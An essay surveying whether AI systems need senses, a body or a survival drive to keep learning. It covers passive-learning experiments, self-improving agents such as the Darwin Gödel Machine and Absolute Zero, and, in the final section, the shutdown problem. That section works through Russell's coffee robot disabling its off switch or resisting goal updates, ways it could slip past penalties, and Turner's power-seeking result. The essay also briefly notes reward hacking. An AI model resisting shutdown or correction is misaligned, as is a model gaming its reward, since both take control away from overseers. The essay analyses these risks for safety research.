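To find out whether learning from text alone limits an agent's development, researchers would need to compare two otherwise similar learners, one with sensory data and one with only text, and see whether the second stopped acquiring abilities sooner. The closest comparison in Chalmers is between versions of GPT-4 with and without vision, which got equal or very similar results on most standardised exams. He expects sensory input to make no difference on text tasks if the text contains the same information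 and the models are powerful enough. But describing everything in text may be impractical, and exams measure what a model has already learned.

Sensory experience may still let an agent learn from much less text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. People learn what a flower is from far fewer words, helped by smelling and touching flowers. This makes sensory experience useful but doesn't make it necessary. The advantage could become important for an agent that has run out of text.

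Running out of text is a more serious problem for continued development. If an agent learns about the world only from what people write, it can't learn about anything that nobody has written down, such as the hospital's new floor wax. It could still reason further about what it already has, as Chalmers' pure thinker does with prime numbers.

To learn that, the agent needs some input of its own, but the input could be a delivery record and needn't resemble sight or touch. Chalmers' working definition counts any input from outside as a sense, including text. Under that definition, it is almost true by definition that an agent needs senses to learn about a changing world. If "senses" means something more like eyes and skin, the evidence shows only that text-trained models have had trouble matching what people report about sensation and movement. Nobody has shown that this prevents them from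 acquiring other abilities.

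## Does acting through a body teach what watching and reading cannot?

With a camera, the cleaning robot could see the hospital's new floor wax before anyone had written about it, but it might not learn that the floor gets slippery when wet. If acting teaches things that watching and reading cannot, the robot may have to drive across the wet floor to learn that.

### What one push can show

Suppose the cleaning robot has hours of video of a hospital corridor. Whenever a certain door is open, the light above it is green, and whenever the door is shut, the light is off. Perhaps opening the door switches on the light, or perhaps a nurse out of view presses a button that opens the door and switches on the light. Both explanations predict the same video, so watching more of it won't help the robot choose between them.

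The robot can find out by pushing the door open. If the light stays off, the door doesn't control it. If the light turns green, the door probably controls it. But a nurse might have pressed the button at that moment, so a careful robot would try again.

P(green | open) is the chance that the light is green when the robot sees an open door. It equals 1 whether the door or the button controls the light. P(green | do(open)) is the chance that the light is green when the robot opens the door itself at a random moment. This is an intervention, which means setting one thing independently of its usual causes. The probability is still 1 if the door controls the light, but it is only 0.3 if the button controls the light and the light is green 30% of the time.

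An agent can intervene without a body, as the coding agent does when it deletes a line and runs the program again. A learner can also use someone else's intervention. A video of a visitor pushing the door would teach the robot just as much as pushing it itself, as long as the robot could tell that nobody had pressed the button. Books and papers also describe many experiments. The advantage of acting is that an agent can run tests nobody has recorded, although some, such as driving into a lift shaft, are too damaging to try.

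### Two kittens on a carousel

In the best-known experiment on acting and learning, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) raised ten pairs of kittens in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked and pulled the other around in a carrier. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten's own steps changed what it saw.

Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. Only the active kittens told the two sides apart. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must move itself to learn to guide its movements by sight.

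In a 1970 follow-up, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It then passed the cliff test with the first eye but failed with the second. This rules out the possibility that riding had simply made the kittens afraid to move.

But it doesn't rule out boredom as an explanation, since a kitten might pay less attention when it rides. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues tested this with kittens that couldn't walk around. Some had toy cars to watch, and others could set a go-cart moving by lifting their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow one, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. Other researchers had also found the original result hard to replicate.

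Held's experiments with adults had a similar history. People wearing prisms that shifted their view adjusted when they walked around, but not when an experimenter pushed them in a wheelchair. Other laboratories found that people could adjust when somebody else moved them or when they didn't move at all. By the late 1970s, most researchers thought that moving oneself helps but is not essential. The kitten experiment is good evidence that acting can be useful, partly because it makes an animal pay attention, but weak evidence that acting is necessary.

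### Learning from somebody else's game

Software can't get bored, so a machine version of the experiment avoids that problem. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) paired two agents on Atari video games. The active agent learned from its own play. The passive agent had the same design and learned from the same data in the same order, but it chose moves only when the researchers tested it. Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that was enough for the active agents.

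These agents estimate how much reward each move will eventually bring, and usually pick the move with the highest estimate. Suppose an agent correctly values "left" at 8 but values "jump" at 12, when jumping is really worth 2. An active agent jumps, gets little, and lowers its estimate. A passive agent starts with the same wrong estimate, but if its partner hardly ever jumps, the records contain too few jumps to correct it, and the passive agent jumps as soon as it gets to play. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different moves in more than 75% of situations on average.

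In a stricter version, Ostrovski and colleagues copied a trained agent, so both began with the same skills. The original stopped learning and kept playing, while the copy learned from the original's play. The copy quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

More varied data reduced the problem. Passive agents did better when their partners made more random moves. A larger store of past play also helped somewhat, mostly by delaying the decline. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that an earlier study got much better results from recorded data because it used 200 million steps of play, while their own agents learned from a store of the latest million. So an agent may be able to learn passively if the records happen to cover the mistakes it is likely to make, but an agent that acts can find those mistakes for itself.

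None of these agents had a physical body or a survival drive, so acting on a screen was enough to produce the advantage. The result also concerns the family of learning methods that estimate the value of moves, and doesn't carry over directly to a language model learning to predict text.

### Recognising movements one has never made

A more specific version of the claim is that people understand others' actions by mentally imitating them. If so, people born without arms should have trouble recognising what others do with their arms.

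*Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without arms, or with very short ones, to 27 people with typical arms. Both groups watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that began at a third of a second and grew longer with each step. The eight recognised the actions after a median of 4.3 steps, compared with 4.7 for the other group, so they needed no more information than people with typical arms.

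The researchers then represented an actor as 12 moving dots at his head and main joints. Seven of the eight participants had legs, and the table compares them with the other group.

| Participants | Arm actions recognised from dots, median of 20 | Other actions recognised from dots, median of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without typical upper limbs | 10 | 18 |
| People with typical limbs | 14 | 17 |

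The eighth person, who had neither typical arms nor legs, did worse on both kinds of action. Both groups recognised nearly all of the same arm actions when a fully visible actor mimed them, so the difficulty came from the dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza had earlier concluded from five of these people that sight alone was enough even with such sparse images. They now think that people recognise familiar actions by sight, and that silent imitation helps when the view is poor.

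Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born without one hand made more errors than amputees and two-handed people when judging whether pictures showed left or right hands. But they had also never seen a hand of their own where the missing one would be, so the result can't separate the effect of moving a hand from the effect of seeing it.

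*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains that, in such studies, if people who lack an experience do as well as everyone else on a task, the task doesn't require that experience. This conclusion applies only to the experience they lack. All eight participants could still look around, speak and act in other ways, so the study shows that people can recognise guitar playing without ever having moved an arm that way, but not what someone who had never acted could learn.

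### Robots that practise

Robots can now improve through their own practice. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) began with a model trained on images and text from the web. They then trained it on records of people steering robots, both to copy the people's movements and to predict how many steps remained before the robot reached its goal.

The robots then practised, using the second skill to score the first. If *d* is the predicted number of remaining steps, the reward for a movement is

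r = d(before) − d(after)

If the prediction drops from 40 steps to 34 as the robot pushes a block towards its target, the reward is +6. If the block then slips and the prediction rises to 50, the reward is −16. The attempt counts as a success when the prediction gets close to zero.

This has the same form as Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, except that the robot is reducing its distance to a goal somebody gave it rather than to its body's set points. The same calculation that models hunger can therefore guide a robot's practice without referring to its survival.

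| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing one block to another, real robots | about 62–63% | about 87–88% | about 20 hours, three or four robots |
| Pushing an artificial banana to a given place, real robots | about 63% | about 85% | about 8 hours, two robots |
| Pushing blocks in simulation, after demonstrations on real robots | about 22% | about 59% | about 3% extra attempts |

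Practice was also more efficient than watching. In one comparison on the block task, spending 10% more robot time on practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while giving the robot eight times as many human demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

A banana tends to spin when a robot pushes it in the wrong place. The demonstrations contained no bananas, but during practice the robots learned to push them at the middle or the tips.

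The robots still relied heavily on people, who chose the tasks. One person watched all the robots and put back any blocks that fell off the table. The success signal came from a frozen copy of the model, which had learned from human demonstrations to recognize progress. In a simulated task, inserting a peg into a socket, the cameras couldn't show whether the peg was fully in, so the researchers added a reward from the simulator. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found that success could fall if practice went on too long. They suspect that the robot had started to raise its predicted score at the expense of the task. The frozen copy can't correct this because it doesn't learn from the robot's new experience.

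*What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides useful standards for judging such results. It audits 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents that use language, though not this experiment. In just 30 of them, an agent used an observed outcome to revise something that changed a later attempt. That isn't an estimate for robotics as a whole, because the researchers chose papers in which they could trace what language did. Another limitation is that one researcher led the coding.

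The audit warns against treating a revised plan as a corrected action, and against crediting one part of a system with the success of the whole. The robot experiment avoids the first mistake, since practice changed what the robots did and they then succeeded more often. The audit also holds that a learned success detector is only as good as its validation in the setting where researchers use it. This matters most for the banana, which the detector had not encountered before, although videos show the robots handling it better.

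The comparison with extra demonstrations supports crediting the robots' improvement to practice, but not to having a physical body, because they also improved in simulation, where their actions had no physical consequences.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) cites RISE, which improves a robot using a learned model of the world, and ENPIRE, which does so in the real world. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes an earlier robot system, MEDAL++, that learns to undo each task as well as do it, so it can practise with little need for people to reset the scene. The survey also lists obstacles that software mostly avoids, including drifting sensors, rare but severe failures and irreversible actions. These obstacles raise doubts about the idea that a vulnerable body promotes learning, because a robot that might break can safely make fewer of the mistakes it learns from.

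### Uses that nobody has listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argued in 2022 that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and that only agents with needs discover new ones. A mop, for example, cleans floors, but it can also wedge a door, reach a switch or fish a can out from under a bed. On this view, a robot that works from a list of uses will miss others that an animal finds because it needs something.

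Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that listing every condition a fact depends on would make the statement too long to use. For example, whether pork belly can be eaten depends on whether it is cooked, whether it is clean, and who is eating it. They take this as a reason to test machines in the real world as well as in text.

Even if no list of uses could be complete, which is plausible, an agent doesn't necessarily need hunger to find a new one. Animals don't have a complete list either, but they find uses by trying things and noticing what works. A machine can do that with any standard of success. The robots had no needs, yet they pushed the banana at its tips without being told to.

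That was a small discovery. The robots found a better way to push something they had already been told to push, which is far from seeing that a banana could prop up a wobbly table. A defender could also say that the instruction served in place of a need of the robots' own. That is fair, but it would mean only that an agent needs some goal to find new uses for things, and the goal doesn't have to be survival.

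### Could a digital world be enough?

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent can get everything it needs from a digital world. By embodiment, they mean being present in physical space. By grounding, they mean that an agent's symbols get consistent meanings from something outside the symbols, which could be a website or a file system. They take four properties as enough for intelligence, after comparing five established definitions:

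- **Motivation.** An agent needs some way to rank situations as better or worse. Symbols alone don't provide a ranking, so it must come from something outside them. Survival is one source, but Ma and Narayanan think that a hard enough digital goal could do the same job.
- **Prediction.** This doesn't even need grounding, since language models predict text very well from its statistical patterns.
- **Understanding causes.** An agent needs to act, observe what changes and act again. The environment must follow consistent rules, but it doesn't have to be physical.
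- **Learning from experience.** An agent needs a way to value outcomes and a way to get better at reaching good ones. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing had both without a body.

The evidence on acting fits the third property well, since an intervention works the same way in software, and the Atari agents benefited from acting on a screen. The examples for the fourth property are mixed. Ma and Narayanan also list the program AlphaFold among agents that learned by trial and error, but it learned to predict protein shapes mainly from shapes that scientists had already worked out.

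Ma and Narayanan then imagine a language model that tries to earn money online. It writes and sells software, compares what each approach earns, and puts more effort into what works. A cooperative person sets the goal, transfers money and gets past checks designed to block bots, but contributes no ideas. The agent has no body of its own and relies on the person's for the steps that require one. They also assume its computing and energy cost almost nothing, so the example can't show how an agent would behave if it had to pay to keep running.

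They still expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems, because a rich and consistent digital world is hard to build. They also accept that a body may be the only practical way to learn how physical things behave, although programs have learned some facts about gravity from images alone. A body could therefore be very useful, and even the quickest route to artificial intelligence, without being necessary.

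The conclusion depends partly on the definitions. If the four properties are enough for intelligence, and a digital agent can have all four, then intelligence doesn't require a body. But the claim that intelligence requires grounding holds only if an intelligent agent must have at least one of the properties that depend on grounding.

But whether an agent needs a body depends partly on what counts as one. Paolo and colleagues would count the money-making agent as embodied, because it senses and changes its environment. By their definition, the agent shows that this loose kind of body is enough. Tan and Jaiswal also allow a body to be virtual, but they reach the opposite conclusion from Ma and Narayanan, partly because they expect a general intelligence to cope with everyday life in the physical world. Ma and Narayanan say that physical intuition isn't required. An agent that writes excellent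 software but can't tell whether a cup will break would meet Ma and Narayanan's standard but not Tan and Jaiswal's.

Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. They treat the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, so a program that only does what people tell it can still count as intelligent. This choice matters especially for continued development, because such a program might learn a great deal while people kept giving it goals, then stop learning when they no longer did.

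## Do systems without a body or a survival drive keep improving?

Ma and Narayanan's money-making agent is imaginary, but researchers have built software that improves without a physical body or a reward for staying in operation. These systems are the main test of the stakes claim, which holds that an agent keeps learning only when its own functioning is at risk. If that claim is true, they should stop improving once people stop teaching them.

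Most of these systems run the same loop. The system proposes something, such as a new puzzle or a change to a program, tests it, and builds on what scores well. A coding agent might rewrite a slow function, run the tests, time the result and keep the new version if it is faster. Some systems use the loop to change a model's weights, the numbers that change as a neural network learns. Others use it to change the software around the model, or a separate program that solves a particular problem.

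### A model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on problems the models made up themselves. Each problem is built from a short Python program, an input and its output. If the program doubles a number, the model may have to predict the output for 4, find an input that gives 8, or write the program from a few examples and a description. The computer checks the answer by running the program, so no person has to grade it.

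The same model sets the problems and solves them. It earns a reward for each correct answer, and another for setting problems of the right difficulty. If *s* is the share of its own attempts at a problem that succeed, the reward for setting it is

r = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

A problem gets a reward of 0.75 if the model solves it in two of eight attempts, and zero if the model always or never solves it. This resembles a reward for learning progress, but it measures how hard the problem is rather than whether the model learned from it.

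Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on standard programming and maths problems that had played no part in this training.

| Starting model | Average before | Average after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

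The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 1.8 points higher than the best earlier model of its size, which trained on problems selected by people. The Qwen model's maths average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it practised only on code. The two larger Qwen models were still improving on the kinds of problem they practised after 200 training steps, while the smallest seemed to level off.

The "zero" in the title refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned from a huge amount of human text, and the researchers chose the three kinds of problem. That choice mattered more than the model's skill at setting problems. In tests on a related model, using only one kind of problem lowered the final average from 46.8 to 43.3, while keeping all three but not training the model to set problems lowered it only to 45.4.

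### An agent that rewrites its own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change would help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a Python program that lets it read, edit and run code. The model's weights never change. The agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own program. The new version then takes a coding test. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next agent to modify. The system favours agents with high scores and few descendants, but it can pick any of them. This matters because a change that lowers the score may prove useful later, as happened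 twice among the ancestors of the best agent.

Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which tests changes to existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. For example, the agents learned to edit a few lines instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent make all the changes, progress tapered off quickly.

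Part of the improvement measured during the search probably came from picking the agent that happened to suit the test. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only 30.7% of the full set. Much of the improvement still carried over to a different benchmark. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score.

Zhang and colleagues say that the underlying model limits what the system can achieve. They also don't know whether it would keep improving beyond a single run, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench.

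Another limit of the system is that agents can't change the procedure that tells them what to improve, which researchers wrote. This works for coding, because an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at editing itself, but getting better at a task like writing poetry doesn't have that effect. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents edit this procedure too. Their agents improved about as much on Polyglot as the earlier system, and also improved at reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading solutions to olympiad maths problems.

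These agents also learned how to improve. For example, they gave themselves a lasting memory and ways to track their own performance. Agents that had developed on paper review and robotics could then produce better maths graders, and nearly all of the advantage came from their revised method of making changes. But the tasks, scoring and underlying models stayed fixed, and the researchers say they haven't yet shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

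*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* lists two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a job.

The Darwin Gödel Machine discards agents that can no longer edit code. This is selection, as in Shkolnikov's virtual Petri dish, and not a survival drive, though a defender of the stakes claim might see it as a struggle for survival.

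### A search for better programs

AlphaEvolve applies the loop to a program that solves a particular problem. Gemini language models propose changes to the program, automated evaluators run and score each version, and the better versions feed into the next proposals (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On more than 50 open maths problems, it matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and improved on it 20% of the time. It also made one step in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1% and so helped slightly to produce its own successor.

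Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further gains. In one case, researchers used it to improve a neural network that plans the flow of electricity through a power grid. The share of test problems for which the network found workable plans rose from 14% to over 88%. Google also uses AlphaEvolve regularly to design chips. These are the company's own accounts of its successes, but other researchers have had similar results with the same method. The open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

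An AlphaEvolve search stops improving when it can't find a better answer, and for some problems no better answer exists. AlphaEvolve then needs another problem whose answers a computer can score.

### How much AI research does AI do?

Research is a harder test because researchers must often decide what to work on before they have a score to improve. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

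Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the figure comes from a six-level scale by the research group Epoch AI. At the "leads" level, AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. One level lower, it does large parts of a task under close direction. Over 90% of the work was at this lower level or above. At the top level, AI would find a problem, work out a solution, test it and put it to use with no human involvement. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached the top level, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

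Anthropic based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models made the ratings, so it is a rough guide at best. EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* still cited the figure in October 2026.

The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. But in a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had raised their output about fourfold, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

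The staff may have overestimated, but the two findings needn't conflict. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that work ten times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of its former time, so it is only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports this kind of limit at Anthropic, where people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

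Anthropic thinks people are still better than models at judging which problems matter and when an approach has reached a dead end. But models are getting better at smaller choices of this kind. In a comparison of possible next steps in research sessions, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step is much easier than choosing a research programme, but it still involves judging what is worth doing. According to the stakes argument, an agent can't do that without something to lose.

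### Who decides what counts as better?

Defenders of the stakes claim can reply that all these systems have an external evaluator and that people choose their problems. AlphaEvolve's evaluator is "typically provided by the user", according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a programmer also supplies instructions and a first version of the program.

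Setting this up can be hard work. Google DeepMind says it prepared most of its maths experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. People also wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests. The Absolute Zero models made up their own problems, but only of the three kinds the researchers chose.

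A system given more freedom still needs a standard for judging improvement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that as these systems become more open-ended, it gets harder to ensure that they keep improving and don't degenerate. The Decoder reports that people still set the overall direction at Anthropic.

The reply is correct about how these systems work, so none of them fully demonstrates continued development, although Absolute Zero comes closest.

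But the reply doesn't show that improvement itself needs a survival drive. Absolute Zero's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 15 points in maths, and the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score on SWE-bench, though neither had anything at stake. If they improved because they had an external evaluator, then an external evaluator can serve the purpose that supposedly required a survival drive.

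A survival drive also depends on things outside the agent. Engineers choose the set points the agent tries to maintain, and the environment determines whether a meal brings the agent closer to them. Running a program to check its output is a similar test, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

Survival has one advantage as a standard, which is that an agent is never done meeting it. If the Darwin Gödel Machine solved every task in its benchmark, it couldn't identify a better agent until somebody wrote harder tasks. A robot has to keep recharging its battery, although it may be able to do so with a routine it already knows.

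This still allows a narrower claim, that an agent needs its own standard for choosing goals once people stop choosing them. Survival could be that standard, but so could learning progress, which MAGELLAN used to choose what to practise, or Absolute Zero's reward for setting problems. That reward might lead a model to set endless difficult but useless puzzles, just as curiosity might lead the cleaning robot to keep studying ripples. A model that had to earn money for its server would have a reason to avoid useless puzzles, but it might also keep doing whatever already paid and learn nothing new. Defenders of a survival drive would need to show that it leads to better choices than the alternatives.

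### When an agent can no longer learn

An agent can also stop improving for reasons unrelated to motivation. For example, developers usually fix a language model's weights after training, so its later experience doesn't change the network. The model can still use what it reads in a conversation, and it may be able to consult saved notes. If the cleaning robot ran on such a model and kept no notes, it might look for a charger when its battery was low, but it wouldn't get any better at finding one, even after a year of practice.

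Letting the weights keep changing can also make a network worse at learning. Dohare and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained neural networks on long sequences of tasks. With standard methods, the networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they learned no better than a much simpler, shallow network. This is different from forgetting, which affects old tasks. The researchers prevented the loss by continually resetting a small fraction of the less-used units to random values.

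A survival drive by itself solves neither problem. It supplies a reward, but a network whose weights are fixed can't learn from any reward. A network that has lost the ability to learn from its mistakes will have the same trouble learning from a reward signal such as hunger.

Christov-Moore and colleagues' "stress" signal opens an agent's policy to revision when the agent's prospects get worse. This revision mechanism would help the agent keep improving, but engineers could make a run of failed tests trigger it just as well. The mechanism would also need a network that can still learn. Together, the mechanism and such a network would let an agent keep learning, but they wouldn't give it a reason to learn one thing rather than another.

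### Experience without a will to survive

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, objects to the term "continual learning". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says the word "continual" should be unnecessary because all learning is continual.

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI is running out of human data from which a strong agent can learn anything new. They want agents to keep learning throughout their lives from the results of their actions. Paolo and colleagues ask for something similar, but Silver and Sutton don't ask for an agent that wants to persist. They also don't require the agent to have its own physical body, since it could act by running code or by operating a telescope or laboratory robot remotely.

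Silver and Sutton want rewards to come from the world. If an expert rates an agent's cake recipe without baking it, the agent can't learn that an odd-looking recipe makes a delicious cake. It can learn this if somebody bakes the cake and reports how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward "grounded", meaning that it measures the consequences of an action. This sense of "grounded" is separate from the question of whether words like "cake" refer to things in the world.

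Their list of possible rewards includes hunger, pain and energy consumption, alongside exam results, profit and climate measurements. An engineer could therefore use a survival drive as a reward, but it would have no special status. They also cite the hypothesis that a single reward might be enough to produce broad intelligence, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex world. That reasoning would apply as much to keeping hospital infections down for fifty years as to survival.

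In their proposal, the user helps decide which signals count. If someone asks for help getting fitter, the system might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward. The agent learns from those measurements every day, and the user's occasional feedback changes how the system combines them, so a little feedback could guide a lot of learning.

The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a program that reached medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by working with proof-checking software. This shows how much an agent can gain from its own experience when a computer can check every step. The essay's health and science assistants are still proposals, and their measurements would be much less reliable than a proof checker. For example, a fitness agent might find ways to raise the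 step count without making anyone fitter.

Silver and Sutton expect users to notice such failures and correct the reward. Defenders of the stakes claim could object that the goals would still belong to the users. Silver and Sutton consider this an advantage because it lets people steer the agent.

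## Will agents come to protect themselves even if no one builds that in?

Users can steer an agent only if they can change its goals or switch it off. In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued that an agent with no survival drive would allow both. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and doesn't supply them. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but machines never evolved, so in AI, they wrote, "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

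If they are right, designers who leave out a survival drive will get a capable machine that doesn't care whether it stays on. But the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner pointed out a gap in this inference on his website, TurnTrout: even if evolution produces a survival instinct, other processes might too.

Omohundro (2008) had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to prevent harm to themselves unless their designers counteract the tendency. He also expected them to improve themselves and to protect their goals from modification. He called these tendencies "drives", but nobody builds them in. They are instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals, as a can-collecting robot recharges so that it can keep collecting cans. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different final goals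 lead to the same few instrumental goals.

### Fetching the coffee

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a post on *LessWrong*, reproduces the argument. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off first, but it can press a button to stop them. Russell said the best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

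Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1, that there is a 10% chance of someone switching the robot off first, and that blocking the switch costs *c*. The robot can expect

- 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone
- 1 − *c* if it blocks the switch.

Blocking is the better choice for the agent whenever *c* is below 0.1, even though the calculation includes no fear and no reward for staying on. If *c* were zero, even a one-in-a-million chance of being switched off would make blocking the better choice.

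LeCun replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once it has delivered the coffee. That is true if it has only one cup to deliver, but an agent that keeps developing for years will usually have goals that last for years. Suppose the robot expects to deliver coffee indefinitely, with each delivery worth 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. The deliveries are worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. A 10% chance that someone switches it off for good before the first delivery lowers this expected total by 10, so the robot gains by blocking the switch if doing so loses it less than 10. The same reasoning applies to a robot that has to keep hospital infections down for fifty years. A long-lasting goal may give an agent a reason to learn without a survival drive, but it also gives the agent a strong reason to avoid being switched off.

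### What a penalty would have to cover

LeCun's main answer was that designers would include safeguards in the objective. Leaving them out would be like building a car without brakes. In the one-cup example, a penalty of 0.2 for blocking the switch is enough, because the robot would then get 0.8 for blocking it and 0.9 for leaving it alone.

To set such a penalty, designers have to know how much the robot could lose. A penalty of 0.2 works for one cup but not for a robot that expects to lose 10. Designers also have to foresee the ways the robot could block the switch. If the penalty covers only holding the switch in place, the robot might lock the door or make its deliveries when nobody is around. It would still benefit from any method that reduces its reward by less than 0.1 in total.

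A penalty on everything that makes the robot less likely to stop before it delivers the coffee would also discourage it from charging its battery, and nobody wants that. Designers therefore have to separate acceptable precautions from unacceptable ones, including in situations they haven't thought of. Richard Mallah, another participant in the debate, said that there are too many caveats to write each one into an objective, and that companies are under pressure to sell AI before it is safe enough.

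LeCun wanted objectives that people could update quickly, and didn't claim that designers could foresee everything. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximising clicks when that caused problems. Russell took the same example as proof that people do put the wrong objective into powerful systems.

The coffee problem also arises when engineers try to update the objective. If there is a 10% chance that an engineer will replace the coffee goal before the delivery, the robot loses 0.1 by its current standard, just as it would from a 10% chance of being switched off, so it has the same reason to prevent the update. LeCun replied that engineers can modify a machine's firmware directly, which is a good answer as long as the machine can't stop them. He also said that essentially no AI system was autonomous in 2019, since systems learned in advance and then carried out a task without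 regard to the objective. This is less reassuring now that coding agents plan and carry out long tasks.

A better objection to Russell's example is that its robot values nothing except coffee. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, and that staying on could help with one and harm another. If the robot also valued its users' wishes, it might treat a request to switch off as a sign that carrying on would do damage. To predict what it would do, we would need to know all its goals and their weights. Russell's example therefore shows that self-preservation can arise without a survival drive, but not how often it will.

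### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tries to answer this question mathematically. Suppose that switching off leads to one final outcome, while staying on allows an agent to reach any of three others. If the rewards for all four come from the same random distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 75% chance that the agent must stay on to reach the best one. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, that chance would be 99%.

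Their proof doesn't depend on random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to "off" in 6 of these and to an "on" outcome in the other 18, so most assignments favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost reaches a single "game over" state, while a player who escapes can still reach thousands of others. Most possible reward functions therefore favour escaping, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

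The result applies to an agent that follows the best possible policy in a world with a finite number of states, all of which it can observe. The agent also has to maximise its average reward over an endless future, so that only the outcome matters and not the route. An agent that cared only about its next reward would have no such preference if each choice led to a single next state. The result also depends on how outcomes are defined. If the robot's reward distinguishes between being off in a clean building and being off in a dirty one, there are two "off" outcomes, and the share that favours staying on falls from 3/4 to 3/5.

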